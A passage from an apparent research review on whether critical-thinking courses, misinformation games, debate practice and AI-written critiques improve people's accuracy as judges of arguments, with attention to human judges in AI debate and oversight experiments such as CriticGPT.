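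Even this small drop may not have been a mistake. A difference of two percentage points between countries isn't strong evidence for a law, and Bishop and colleagues suggest that the students may have become more humble about what they could conclude. Bishop later adds, in *Crafting a Critical Thinking Course that Sticks with Students*, that they may have grown wary of any argument their critical thinking teacher gave them.

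The course also had large effects on two other rules, one about money already spent and one about extreme results tending to be followed by more ordinary ones. The questions on those rules had no counterparts with sound reasoning, so they cannot show by themselves whether students could tell flawed reasoning from sound. Students did not improve on the gambler's fallacy, but most already rejected it before the course.

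The experiment's main weakness is that students chose their own classes. The two groups gave similar ratings at the start, so a difference in initial ability cannot explain the result, but students who sign up for critical thinking may be more eager to learn it. The test also had the same format throughout, with one question per rule, and one of the researchers taught the course. A reader of Bishop's account objected that students who had taken a critical thinking class would naturally do better on a test of it, whether or not they had become better thinkers. Bishop replied that the test used the kinds of arguments people meet in everyday life, such as whether the lives already lost in a war are a reason to continue it. That partly answers the objection, but the students knew they were evaluating arguments, and outside a survey they would first have to notice that there was one.

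#### Sixteen months later

Bishop and colleagues invited everyone to answer new questions 16 months after the course, and 94 people did, only 28 of them from the critical thinking classes. On the four rules where the course had improved students' performance, the trained students still rated the flawed arguments 1.1 to 2.6 points lower than the untrained students did. According to Bishop and colleagues, most earlier successes in reducing such biases were about half a standard deviation and were measured within a few weeks, so an effect of this size after more than a year is unusual.

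The ratings of sound arguments are less encouraging. At the end of the course, the trained students among these 94 rated one sound argument about the same as the untrained students did and the other 0.4 points higher. After 16 months, they rated two new sound arguments 0.5 and 0.7 points lower than the untrained students did. The smaller difference could easily be due to chance, the larger one is borderline, and the questions had changed since the first test. The trained students' general wariness may have outlasted some of their skill, but it would take a larger follow-up to find out.

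### Naming the right flaw

Shorter training can teach people to name a flaw. In *A Scalable, Versatile Approach for Improving Critical Thinking Skills* (2022), Motz, Fyfe and colleagues gave people recruited online a short lesson on six common errors, including overgeneralising from a biased sample and claiming that a treatment works without a control group. They then randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first practised on 28 short scenarios, picking the error from a list that included "no error" and learning whether they were right. In one scenario, a researcher has a hundred children with ADHD watch cartoons of animals while keeping still, finds fewer symptoms six months later, and concludes that the therapy works. The second group did similar exercises on ordinary psychology, and the third did no exercises.

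Before the lesson, 85% of the 253 people who finished the study agreed that they were skilled at critical thinking, but on average participants correctly explained the flaws in only 2.4 of the 6 flawed arguments in the test. The group that practised spotting errors improved by 1.33 arguments, compared with 0.46 for the group that practised psychology and 0.41 for the group that did no practice. Since everybody had the lesson, the difference of almost one argument came from about 37 minutes of practice at spotting errors.

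Every argument in the test was flawed, so the false-alarm rate, d′ and c cannot be calculated. However, participants received full marks only if they described the main problem and nothing else, which limited how much suspicion alone could raise their scores. If they had only become more suspicious, and had guessed one of the six errors for each argument they had missed, they would have gained about 0.6 arguments, less than half their actual gain. They had evidently learned to match flawed arguments with the right error. But with six errors fresh in mind, they might also find one in a sound argument. *Learning to Call Bullsh\*t via Induction* (2023), which describes a similar randomised experiment and a pilot in an online college course, predicts that such practice will help people resist misinformation. That would depend on how they treat accurate information, which a test containing only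 flawed arguments cannot measure.

Multiple-choice questions also keep suspicion from raising a score, because someone who distrusts every answer equally gains nothing. Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, used the logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, each of which has one correct answer. The students in their experiment spent a 12-week seminar diagramming the arguments in philosophy papers to show which claims supported which, and got individual feedback each week. They improved on the test by 0.71 standard deviations more than a comparison group. If the gains follow a bell curve, the average seminar student improved more than about three quarters of the comparison students. In blind grading, the seminar students' final essays also showed a better understanding of arguments.

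That is good evidence of better analysis, but the researchers did not assign students to the seminar at random, and students who choose a weekly seminar on argument diagrams may be unusually interested in arguments. The training was also intensive and combined the diagrams with practice and feedback, so it is hard to isolate the diagrams' effect.

### Objecting to one's own side

People are much readier to object to some conclusions than to others, and a single measure of suspicion can hide this. *Learning to reason* (Perkins, 2019) describes twelve experiments on how people reason about social and political issues. In most of them, participants wrote down their thoughts on a question that reasonable people could answer either way. Almost everyone gave more arguments for their own view than against it. High school students about to take a reasoning course, for instance, gave an average of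 2.6 arguments for their view and 1.2 against.

The course consisted of 16 one-hour lessons over four weeks. Students practised thinking of reasons against their own position. They also criticised arguments, including their own, by asking whether each reason was true and relevant and whether the set of reasons was complete. Afterwards, the 37 students gave an average of 1.1 more arguments against their own view, nearly twice as many as before, with no reliable increase in arguments for it. Students in a year-long high school debate class gave one more argument for their own side and no more for the other, although they had been taught to attend to both. First-year law students showed no reliable increase in either kind of argument.

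These courses had no untrained comparison group. But Perkins's earlier research found that ordinary education adds only about a tenth of an argument a year, so the reasoning students probably would not have improved as much in a month without the course.

In another of the experiments, 20 high school students gave an average of 0.7 arguments against their own view unprompted. When an interviewer then asked general questions that gave no help with the issue itself, they added an average of 4.9 more. They had been able to find objections but hadn't looked for them. Three of the 20 changed their minds. Because the issues had no agreed answer, nobody can say whether those three corrected a mistake or made one, and the same applies to the benefits of the reasoning course. A more balanced list of arguments might help a judge, but Perkins did not measure whether it led to more accurate verdicts.

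### Games against misinformation

News headlines are useful for studying this question because researchers can check whether they are true. Much of the training in judging them is based on inoculation theory, which holds that exposure to a weakened dose of misleading techniques, such as emotional language, helps people resist them later, much as a vaccine helps them resist a virus. In early experiments on Bad News and Go Viral!, two browser games built on this idea, players rated false news as less reliable after playing.

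Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, used signal detection theory to reanalyse five studies of games meant to help people spot fake news. Participants had rated headlines on a scale, so the researchers could treat each point on the scale as a possible cutoff between true and false and calculate a pair of error rates for it. These pairs form a curve, and the area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen true headline gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one. An area of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When the true and false headlines were comparable, playing the games did not increase the area, but it did make people more likely to call any headline false.

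Average ratings can conceal this, especially when the true headlines are too easy. Suppose a player calls 50% of false headlines false, along with 1% of very obviously true ones. If the player only becomes readier to answer "false", these figures might rise to 69% and 3%. The gap between them grows from 49 points to 66, which looks like better judgement, but d′ is about 2.3 both times.

Four research teams later repeated one of the original experiments on Bad News using more true tweets. Each time, playing the game reduced belief in false tweets, as the original researchers had found, but it also reduced belief in true ones by the same or nearly the same amount. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite an experiment by Clayton and colleagues in which just a general warning about misleading information on social media made people believe both true and false headlines less. They argue that disbelieving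 the truth can be the more harmful mistake, since someone who rejects good evidence about a vaccine may go unvaccinated.

The main reply, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026), is a much larger reanalysis of 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that both games and videos consistently improved discrimination without shifting response bias. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls it a direct rebuttal of the earlier paper.

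The larger analysis is probably the better guide to the average effect of this kind of training, and it uses the right measure. But an average over 33 experiments can include some games that teach people to tell true items from false ones and some that teach distrust, so it does not show that each game works. It would also help to know how difficult the true items were in each experiment. Both sides have a stake in the outcome. Sander van der Linden, who co-wrote the larger analysis, helped to design Bad News, while Modirrousta-Galian and Higham have since developed a rival form of training. *Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions*, a review of such games, treats the question as still in dispute.

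### Practice on true and false headlines

The rival training leaves out the lesson about techniques. In Modirrousta-Galian, Seabrooke and colleagues (2026), *An Inductive Learning Intervention to Improve News Veracity Discernment*, trained participants first saw 32 headlines with correct labels, in groups of eight true and eight false ones. They then classified another 32, learning after each whether they were right, but were never told what to look for. The three experiments had 1,135 participants in total, about half of them in untrained comparison groups. Participants rated about 30 new headlines on a scale from 1 (certainly false) to 6 (certainly true).

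| | Area under the curve, untrained and trained | Effect on ratings of false headlines | Effect on ratings of true headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (214 people) | 0.70 and 0.75 | −0.31 | −0.05 |
| Experiment 2 (483 people) | 0.73 and 0.76 | −0.19 | +0.06 |
| Experiment 3 (438 people) | 0.74 and 0.78 | −0.44 | −0.15 |

The training improved discrimination slightly. Under the usual assumption of two normal distributions with equal variance, the areas under the ROC curves correspond to gains in d′ of 0.1 to 0.2. Across all three experiments, discrimination rose by 0.24 standard deviations and readiness to answer "false" rose by 0.43. Relative to how much people differ from one another, the training therefore increased their readiness to answer "false" more than their discrimination.

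However, response bias can shift without people becoming suspicious of everything. The judge from an earlier example flags 50% of flawed answers and 20% of sound ones, which gives a d′ of 0.84 and a c of 0.42. Suppose training makes flawed answers look worse to this judge by half a unit on the d′ scale but doesn't change how sound answers look. The judge will now flag 69% of flawed answers and still 20% of sound ones. d′ rises to 1.34 and c falls to 0.17, even though the judge treats sound answers as before. An improvement of this kind always lowers c by half as much as it raises d′.

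Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues argue that this is mostly what happened in their experiments, and the ratings of true headlines support their claim in the first two. In the third, which had the clearest improvement, trained participants also rated true headlines reliably lower, though the drop was about a third as large as for false headlines. The training in that experiment seems to have produced both some improvement in judgement and some general distrust.

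Only the second experiment gave the comparison group an equally long activity, 15 minutes of Pac-Man. In that experiment, the increase in the area under the curve was not statistically reliable, though a separate analysis of the ratings did find a reliable improvement. Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues suspect that participants became discouraged, because the practice headlines grew harder while badges showed them their falling scores. The increase became reliable when they excluded the 76 trained participants whose scores had fallen most, but removing people who did badly from only the trained group tends to make any training look better. When the researchers retested people from this experiment a month later, they found no remaining effect.

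### Learning when not to object

The semester course improved discrimination far more than the practice with headlines did, likely in part because it lasted much longer. The students also had everything they needed to criticise the argument about Moldova on the page, and they could tell from the rule they had learned what would fix it. A student who has learned that causal arguments need controls has a reason to stop objecting when an argument includes a comparison with similar countries. A headline and a picture rarely contain the evidence for a claim, so readers have to rely on what they already know and on how the claim sounds.

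Advice about the typical tone of false news can mislead people. False news contains more negative language on average, but much accurate reporting is negative too. Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues cite an analysis of 141,208 headlines about COVID-19 from reputable news organisations, of which 52% evoked negative feelings, 30% positive feelings and 18% neither. A reader who learned to distrust all emotional headlines would reject 82% of these. Untrained people already distinguish true headlines from false ones fairly well, and in an earlier study they reported using a rule they could describe for only 6% of their ratings. Teaching them a weak rule might therefore replace better judgement.

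The students' rule was valid, but they applied it under instructions to assume that the facts were true. A debate judge cannot assume this, because a debater who knows that the judge looks for a comparison group could invent one.

Feedback can help people learn when their objections are wrong, provided that it covers sound items. In an additional experiment, Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues removed the labels and feedback from their training and left only the headlines. People did not get better at telling true headlines from false ones, but they rated both as less credible than before. Looking for falsehoods without learning which suspicions were correct apparently only made them more suspicious, though this experiment had no comparison group. Adding exercises with feedback to two inoculation games, Bad News and Harmony Square, made players better at telling real news from false news than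 players of the games without feedback, mainly because they recognised more of the real news as real.

Feedback alone is not enough. Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023), in *Effects of inductive learning and gamification on news veracity discernment*, had already tried practice with feedback on 282 people, using 42 headlines, and it did not work. The later version used 50% more headlines and combined labelled examples with practice, so it is hard to say which change mattered. People may need many examples before feedback on individual headlines helps them judge new ones.

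The share of flawed items in the training material may matter too. In the lesson that Motz and colleagues gave to all their participants, six of the seven test scenarios contained an error. That is efficient for teaching people to recognise errors, but it also teaches them that most arguments have one. If people want as many correct verdicts as possible, the best threshold depends on how common flaws are:

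best c = ln(share of sound items / share of flawed items) / d′

For a judge with a d′ of 1.5, the most accurate threshold (c) is about −1.19 when six items in seven are flawed. The judge would then flag 97% of flawed items and 67% of sound ones, and would be right 88% of the time. If the judge kept that threshold for work in which only one item in ten is flawed, accuracy would fall to 39%, and most of the errors would be objections to sound work. The most accurate threshold for the new material, a c of about 1.46, would raise accuracy to 91%, but the judge would catch only 24% of the flaws. Where missing a flaw is much worse than raising a false alarm, the right threshold lies between the two, so people training judges would have to tell them how often to expect a flaw and how serious it is to miss one.

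## What practice in debating does to debaters' own beliefs

Competitive debaters get a lot of practice criticising arguments, but always for a side someone else has chosen. In experiments at debating tournaments, being assigned a side moved debaters' own beliefs slightly towards it within minutes. School and university debate programmes seem to improve reading and scores on critical thinking tests, but studies of them have not measured whether debaters judge disputed questions more accurately.

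### When chance picks the side

Politicians and lawyers often argue for views they already hold, so it is hard to tell whether arguing for a view made them believe it. Debating tournaments avoid this problem because debaters don't choose their side. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions, two in person in 2019 and two online during the pandemic. In each round, a random draw decided who argued for the motion and who argued against it. One motion was that the EU's introduction of freedom of movement was regrettable. Debaters then had 15 minutes to prepare, without research, and debated for about an hour.

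Right before and right after the debate, the researchers measured three things:

- **Factual beliefs.** Debaters gave the probability that a statement was true, where its truth would help one side. For the motion on free movement, one statement was that over 35% of UK citizens in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country.
- **Confidence.** Debaters gave the probability that the side in favour would win most of the debates on the same motion in other rooms. This leaves out their own debate, so it measures how strong they think the case is, not how good they think they are.
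- **Attitudes.** Debaters divided money between a neutral charity and one that campaigned for one side, choosing from nine possible splits.

Debaters could win a prize for accurate probabilities. If p is the stated probability, and R is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, then

chance of winning the prize = 1 − (R − p)²

Under this rule, debaters do best by reporting what they really believe.

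The two sides had the same factual beliefs at the start of the tournament. After the debaters learned their sides and prepared, these gaps appeared:

| Gap between the two sides | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence | 5.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Attitudes (steps between splits) | 0.10, not reliable | 0.20 |

Both sides seem to have moved about equally, so the typical debater shifted by three or four percentage points. Someone who would have called a statement that helped their side 50% likely now called it about 54% likely. The gap in factual beliefs between the two sides was larger than the 4.6-point gap between debaters whose politics favoured the motion and those whose politics did not.

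Hearing the other side did not clearly undo the shift. Debaters did take in opposing arguments, and those at the online tournaments could list 3.5 of them after the debate, up from 2.8 before. The gap in factual beliefs narrowed by about 2 points, give or take about 4, so the debate may have closed most of the gap or even widened it slightly. The gap in confidence did not narrow either. It appears to grow in the table partly because only the online tournaments measured confidence after the debate, and the gap there was already 6.9 points beforehand. On the second day of those tournaments, a gap of about 4 points in factual beliefs remained, although the debaters had argued about other motions in the meantime.

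However, the debates may have weakened political disagreement. The gap associated with debaters' politics fell from 4.6 points to 1.4 after the debate. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that it shrank because many debaters were arguing against their own political leanings, so the debate did not reinforce those leanings. The drop is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

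### How much accuracy the shift costs

Debaters in these tournaments are assigned sides at random, so self-persuasion moves their beliefs towards the truth about as often as away from it. It still makes those beliefs slightly less accurate on average, because a shift in a random direction adds the square of its size to the average squared error. A shift of 4 percentage points adds 0.04², or 0.0016, which is tiny compared with the 0.25 that a person would score by always answering 50%.

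Schwardmann and colleagues estimate a larger loss of accuracy by comparing debaters with the tournaments' adjudicators, who answered the same questions but had no side to defend. The adjudicators' answers gave them a 69.3% chance of winning the prize, compared with about 65.5% for debaters. The difference in squared error is nearly 0.04, more than twenty times what a uniform 4-point shift would produce. The shift would add more error if it were concentrated in a few debaters, but even if one in ten moved by 40 points, it would explain less than half of the difference. The adjudicators probably also knew more, or answered more carefully. Both groups did worse than someone who answered 50% every time, who would have had a 75% chance of winning.

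Always arguing for the same side is more worrying, because the shifts in belief would not cancel out. If that side is wrong, each round of arguing could take the person further from the truth. The tournaments cannot show how far this would go, because debaters got a new motion and a new side each round.

### Why experienced debaters still persuade themselves

Debaters with more than the median years of experience had a gap in factual beliefs of about 4 points, compared with 10 for the others. The gap in confidence was about 6 points in both groups. Experience may not have caused the smaller gap in factual beliefs, since those who stay in debating for years may have been more careful about facts to begin with. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros did not reliably reduce either gap.

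Debaters seem to know about the bias. When the researchers asked adjudicators at the online tournaments to predict each side's factual beliefs, the adjudicators predicted a gap of 10.5 points, somewhat more than the actual 7.8.

Debaters' confidence and factual beliefs shift partly because they search for arguments unevenly. After 15 minutes of preparation, they had on average almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 44% of the shift in confidence but only 14% of the shift in factual beliefs, though separating causes in this way requires strong assumptions. The debaters' mistake is to treat the arguments they found as a fair sample, which is roughly what Mercier and Sperber's theory of reasoning would predict.

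Believing their own case may also help debaters win. Imperfect Cognitions' *Persuasion and self-persuasion* (2020) describes an earlier laboratory experiment in which people became more confident about their performance on an intellectual test when they learned that they could earn money by persuading others. Raising people's confidence also made them more persuasive. At the tournaments, debaters whose beliefs matched their assigned side got slightly higher scores, but the evidence is borderline. If the effect is real, self-persuasion slightly raises scores, which would help explain why debaters still persuade themselves after years of experience.

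### What debate programmes have been shown to improve

A few points of bias in each debate might be acceptable if debating improves thinking in general. A 1999 meta-analysis found that teaching communication skills improved critical thinking, and that competitive speech and debate had the largest effect. Among studies that followed people over time, the correlation was 0.18. The analysis describes this as a 44% increase in critical thinking ability. That figure is easy to misread because it comes from a way of presenting correlations that converts 0.18 into success rates of 41% and 59%, and 59 is 44% more than 41. The same correlation is equivalent to a difference in average scores of about 0.37 standard deviations, which is a modest effect.

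People taking a critical thinking test typically have to decide whether a conclusion follows from a passage or identify what the passage assumes. These skills should be useful to a judge, but the passages are short, the questions have agreed answers, and nobody is trying to mislead the test taker.

The best recent evidence comes from Boston schools. In *Resolved*, Schueler and Larned (2024) followed 3,515 students who took part in policy debate, in which teams of two research one political topic for a school year. Students who join a debate team tend to be better readers already, so the researchers compared each student's test scores in years with and without debate. Reading scores were 0.13 standard deviations higher in the years with debate, about two thirds of a normal year's progress. The gain was larger on questions about the main idea of a passage or the evidence for a claim (0.10)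 than on grammar and vocabulary (0.06). Students who started with the lowest reading scores gained more than twice as much as those who started with the highest.

Schueler and Larned argue that students are unlikely to have just joined the team in years when they were doing well, because the effect was much smaller on mathematics than on reading. But mathematics scores also rose, by 0.06 standard deviations. If debate does nothing for mathematics, that rise suggests students were doing somewhat better in general in those years, which might also explain up to half of the reading gain. Alternatively, debate may make students more engaged with school, which would help in both subjects.

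Debaters were also more likely to finish high school within five years (80% versus 68%) and to enter college (53% versus 41%). The comparison group here was similar students at schools without a debate team, and Schueler and Larned cannot rule out that the debaters were more ambitious from the start. Even if debate caused the whole difference, it may have done so without changing how well students weigh evidence. College entry depends on motivation, money and knowing people who have been to college. Tournaments often take place on college campuses, with current or former college debaters as adjudicators, which could encourage a student to apply.

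Better reading comprehension could still help a judge in AI debates, since some of the mistakes that Khan and colleagues examined came from misreading or overlooking evidence. But a judge who understands a passage also has to decide whether to believe it and whether the other side has a better case, and reading tests don't measure those skills. Schueler and Larned call for better measures of critical thinking and of the ability to tell fact from opinion.

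### Whether able reasoners are more biased

Some psychologists have suspected that better reasoners are worse at judging disputed questions because they are better at defending what they already believe. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) reports two experiments on gun control and affirmative action with 262 American students. In one task, the students could read 8 of 16 arguments, each labelled with the name of an organisation that showed which side it supported. In another, they rated the strength of four arguments for a policy and four against it. The students were instructed to be even-handed.

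Students generally rated arguments for their own side as stronger and spent longer on opposing arguments, mostly finding fault with them. The third of students who knew the most about politics did this more consistently than the third who knew the least. When they could choose what to read, the most knowledgeable students took 70 to 75% of their arguments from organisations on their own side. Their opinions were more extreme after reading.

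The results are less damning than they look. The comparisons between the best- and worst-informed students usually involved only about 20 people in each group, and the difference in how they rated arguments was clearer for affirmative action than for gun control. The students were also compared by political knowledge, which is not the same as skill in reasoning. Because the issues had no correct answer, the experiments cannot show whether the well-informed students became less accurate. Taber and Lodge acknowledge that someone who has thought hard about an issue may be right to trust that thinking over a new argument from a political opponent.

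Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, used a problem that does have a correct answer. In an example of this kind of problem from *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, and it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. Crime therefore rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without, so the data favour gun control. Many people instead see that 223 is more than 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime.

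When Kahan and colleagues presented such data as the results of a skin-rash treatment, people who were good with numbers did much better than others. When they presented the same data as the results of a gun ban, answers split along political lines, and the split was larger among people who were good with numbers. They concluded that able people use their ability selectively, to protect the views of their political group.

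A group with a larger political split can still be more accurate. Suppose people who are bad with numbers read the data correctly 40% of the time when the result suits their politics and 35% when it does not, while people who are good with numbers manage 80% and 60%. The second group has a gap of 20 points instead of 5, but its members would make better judges because they are more accurate on both kinds of result.

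Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the test on five contentious issues with a large, nationally representative sample of Americans. People were again more accurate when the result suited their politics. But more numerate people were more accurate whether or not the result suited them, and the extra polarisation among them did not reappear. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* cites an earlier preregistered replication that also did not find more bias among the more numerate. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, more numerate people were better at telling the results of two fictitious studies apart, but the evidence on whether they favoured their own side more was inconclusive.

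Some evidence points in the other direction. According to PsyPost's *Study finds coronavirus-related polarization is stronger among people higher in cognitive ability*, a survey of 1,267 Americans in 2020 found that the political divide over COVID-19 was wider among people who did better on tests of numerical skill and vocabulary. But people with higher scores may know more about the positions of their party's leaders and newspapers, which would divide them even if they reasoned no more selectively than anyone else.

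The replications are more relevant to accuracy and use better samples, so the claim that ability makes people more biased now looks doubtful. The ordinary bias towards welcome conclusions is still supported, and able people have it too. However, none of these studies involved training. Being good with numbers helps people work out the correct answer, whereas practice in debating mainly teaches them to defend the answer they were given.

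### Arguing for one side and judging between two

An advocate looks for the best reasons to accept a given conclusion, while a judge has to work out which conclusion the reasons support. Suppose seven pieces of evidence favour one answer and three favour another. An advocate for the second answer does the job well by finding all three and making them memorable, but a judge who did only that would get the question wrong. The judge also needs to know the evidence for the first answer and how strong each piece is, which the advocate can ignore except when preparing a reply.

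Debaters also get little feedback on whether they judge claims correctly. Adjudicators score how well they argued, and motion writers try to choose motions with reasonable arguments on both sides. A debater who wins learns that the speech worked but not whether its conclusion was true. Practice with news headlines made people more accurate at judging them only when they could find out which ones were false, and tournaments don't offer comparable feedback.

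Some skills could still carry over. Debaters have to anticipate objections, and a judge who can work out the best reply to a speech is less likely to accept the speech just because the opponent missed that reply. Policy debate may be especially good practice, because students spend a year on one topic and may have to argue either side of it. Experienced debaters' factual beliefs also shifted less, which fits the idea that practice teaches people to separate the position they argue from what they believe. The adjudicators, most of whom have debated themselves, were more accurate than the debaters.

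The confidence question is stronger evidence against carryover because it resembles a judge's task. Debaters assess which side has the better case by predicting how debates in other rooms will turn out. Experienced debaters were as biased in their answers as beginners. The high school debate students Perkins studied learned to produce more arguments, but only for their own side. People who reported more debating experience were also no more accurate at judging the detective-story debates.

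None of these studies randomly assigned people to months of debating practice and then tested them as judges, so the question remains open. The tournament results measure what happens to people who currently have a side, so they don't show that former debaters make bad judges. A judge in an AI debate has no side unless the question touches on something the judge already believes. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people examine arguments against their beliefs for longer, try harder to refute them and rate them as weaker. Trained debaters may be better at refuting such arguments, which would help them against bad ones but could also help them dismiss good ones.

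The timing of when people learn their side may matter as much as their skill. Schwardmann and colleagues cite an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which 94 people negotiated over a fictitious lawsuit. Those who knew which party they would represent before they read the case disagreed more about a fair settlement than those who found out afterwards, by about one standard deviation. A later replication found an effect about half as large. Reading the evidence before having a side reduced this disagreement without any training. For the same reason, even a skilled debater is a poor choice to judge an answer they have just argued for.

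## Do AI critiques improve people's verdicts or only the number of faults they find?

An AI critic can give people objections to an answer that they wouldn't look for themselves, and its help leads them to find more flaws. But the researchers who first showed this counted flaws rather than correct verdicts. Later experiments measured people's verdicts, mostly with other kinds of AI help. In the largest of them, people became more accurate where the AI was right and much less accurate where it was wrong.

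A critique can correct a wrong verdict only if the critic states the flaw and the judge then notices it, accepts that it is real and serious, and changes the verdict. The success rates of these steps multiply. Suppose a critic states the flaw in 80% of wrong answers, and the judge notices 90% of those flaws, accepts 60% of the ones noticed, and then changes the verdict 90% of the time. The critiques would correct only 39% of the wrong verdicts. Raising the share of flaws the critic states to 95% would increase this to 46%, while raising the share the judge accepts to 90% would increase it to 58%.

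Critics also object to sound answers. If this critic objects to 40% of them and the judge accepts 30% of the false objections, the critiques will overturn about 10% of the right verdicts. A judge who became more trusting and accepted 90% of all objections, true or false, would correct 58% of the wrong verdicts but overturn 29% of the right ones. A judge can correct more wrong verdicts while overturning fewer right ones only by getting better at telling true objections from false ones.

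### More flaws found in summaries and code

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues asked people to find flaws in short summaries of stories and articles. Those who saw critiques by a language model found about 50% more flaws than those who did not. In summaries that were deliberately misleading, people with critiques found the intended flaw 50% more often. The second result is stronger because the researchers knew in advance that the flaw was there.

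Most of the flaws that people listed with help came directly from the model's critiques. For every ten flaws people found without help, they listed roughly fifteen with it, about ten from the model and five of their own. The drop in their own contribution may be harmless, since the model could have found the same flaws first, but people may also have searched less once they had a list.

An AI critic can detect a flaw in an answer but fail to state it. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could explain the flaw in a critique. They found no clear sign that the gap between the two abilities narrowed as models got larger, and concluded that even large models had relevant knowledge that they left out of their critiques.

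Two years later, McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that criticises code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs, aiming for bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three tries. Other contractors, who reported a median of five years' experience with the programming language, reviewed the programs without help. They spent about 50 minutes on each review and could run the code. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mostly because the contractors wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they lacked specialist knowledge or the bugs were hard.

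A critic can also catch more bugs by writing more, but the longer critiques contained more invented bugs and quibbles. CriticGPT therefore produced several possible critiques of each program and selected the one with the highest value of

predicted quality rating + length weight × number of passages criticised

Increasing the length weight produces critiques that report more real bugs and more imaginary ones. The number of bugs a critic catches therefore depends partly on a setting its developers choose, just as a judge's hit rate depends on how readily the judge objects.

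When contractors started from CriticGPT's draft critique, they often deleted some of its comments but less often added their own. These human-AI teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. So the contractors' judgment helped somewhat, mainly by removing false objections.

These critics are far weaker than current models, which presumably find more. But better critics don't solve the problem of measurement.

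### Why more flaws need not mean better verdicts

Suppose a reviewer checks ten answers, five of which are wrong. Without help, the reviewer finds ten flaws in three of the wrong answers, rejects those three and accepts the rest, so eight of the ten verdicts are right. With an AI critic, the reviewer finds five more flaws, a 50% increase, but they are all in the same three answers, so the verdicts don't change.

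If some of the extra objections are false and the reviewer believes them, accuracy can even fall, because the reviewer rejects sound answers too.

The experiments with CriticGPT cannot rule this out. Both main test sets consisted of programs with a known bug, so there were no sound programs for measuring false alarms. The contractors who rated the critiques also saw a description of the known bug, which made their ratings more consistent. A supervisor who depends on a critic has no such description and must decide both whether the objection is true and whether the program is acceptable. CriticGPT was evidently good at stating flaws, but the experiments do not show how many verdicts its critiques would have corrected or how many they would have made wrong.

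CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in answers that earlier raters had called flawless, which comes closer to correcting a verdict. But the value of such a search depends on how many false objections people have to read for each real error.

### Knowing the answer or deferring to the AI

Counting correct verdicts has a different problem, because people can be right just by believing an AI that is usually right. Recchia and colleagues suspected that this had happened in a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. Bowman and colleagues had suggested that tactics such as cross-examining the model helped.

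In the reanalysis by Recchia and colleagues, people who got a factual question right had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, and those who got it wrong had sent 5.6. People did best on questions where they sent no messages. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered on their own if they knew the answer, and otherwise deferred to the model.

A person who answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers on the rest can be more accurate than either alone, without anybody evaluating an argument. Suppose the person knows the answers to 40% of the questions and, working alone, would guess among four options on the rest, for an accuracy of 55%. The model is right 70% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they will be right on the 40% that the person knows and on 70% of the others, for a total of 82%. But the person corrects none of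 the model's mistakes on unfamiliar questions, where oversight is most needed. If the person knows none of the answers, the combined accuracy is just the model's.

The reanalysis is suggestive, but people probably talk longer about harder questions, which alone would produce the same pattern. The pattern also did not appear on questions about long stories that people had no time to finish. Hardly anyone could have known those answers in advance, so the strategy cannot explain any gains there.

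#### Two experiments with people

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions after talking to GPT-3.5. Half also read an AI-written argument for each option, in effect a debate with no rebuttals. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People were right 69% of the time without the arguments and 73% with them. Neither group beat the model, and with fewer than 400 verdicts in each group, the four-point difference between them could easily be chance.

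In the second experiment, 106 freelancers had much more time. They answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question and knew that its answers were usually but not always right. Half of them also saw GPT-4's guidelines for checking that answer, which listed six questions to look into. Everyone then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Their final accuracy was 73% with the guidelines and 74% without. Someone who always agreed with GPT-4 would have scored 75%.

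The freelancers moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so they weren't completely credulous. But the guidelines did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People with the guidelines moved towards wrong answers as much as the others did and towards right answers slightly less, so the guidelines seem to have made people a little more doubtful only of correct answers.

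Here the flaw was usually lost at the first two steps. The guidelines suggested where to look for problems in an answer but did not state what was wrong. Experts judged that 39% of the guidelines for the 12 wrong answers were likely to lead a layperson in a useful direction. Participants who found nothing against GPT-4's answer often took this as support for it. One wrote that no information had specifically disputed the answer, so the AI had to be correct. But a person who knows little about surgery may read a contradiction without recognising it. A critique that named the mistake might have worked better, but this experiment did not include one.

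Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which an oversight procedure made people more accurate than reading a leading model's answer and supporting argument. That baseline is harder to beat than an adviser who has to defend the wrong answer half the time.

### Evidence with and without the AI's opinion

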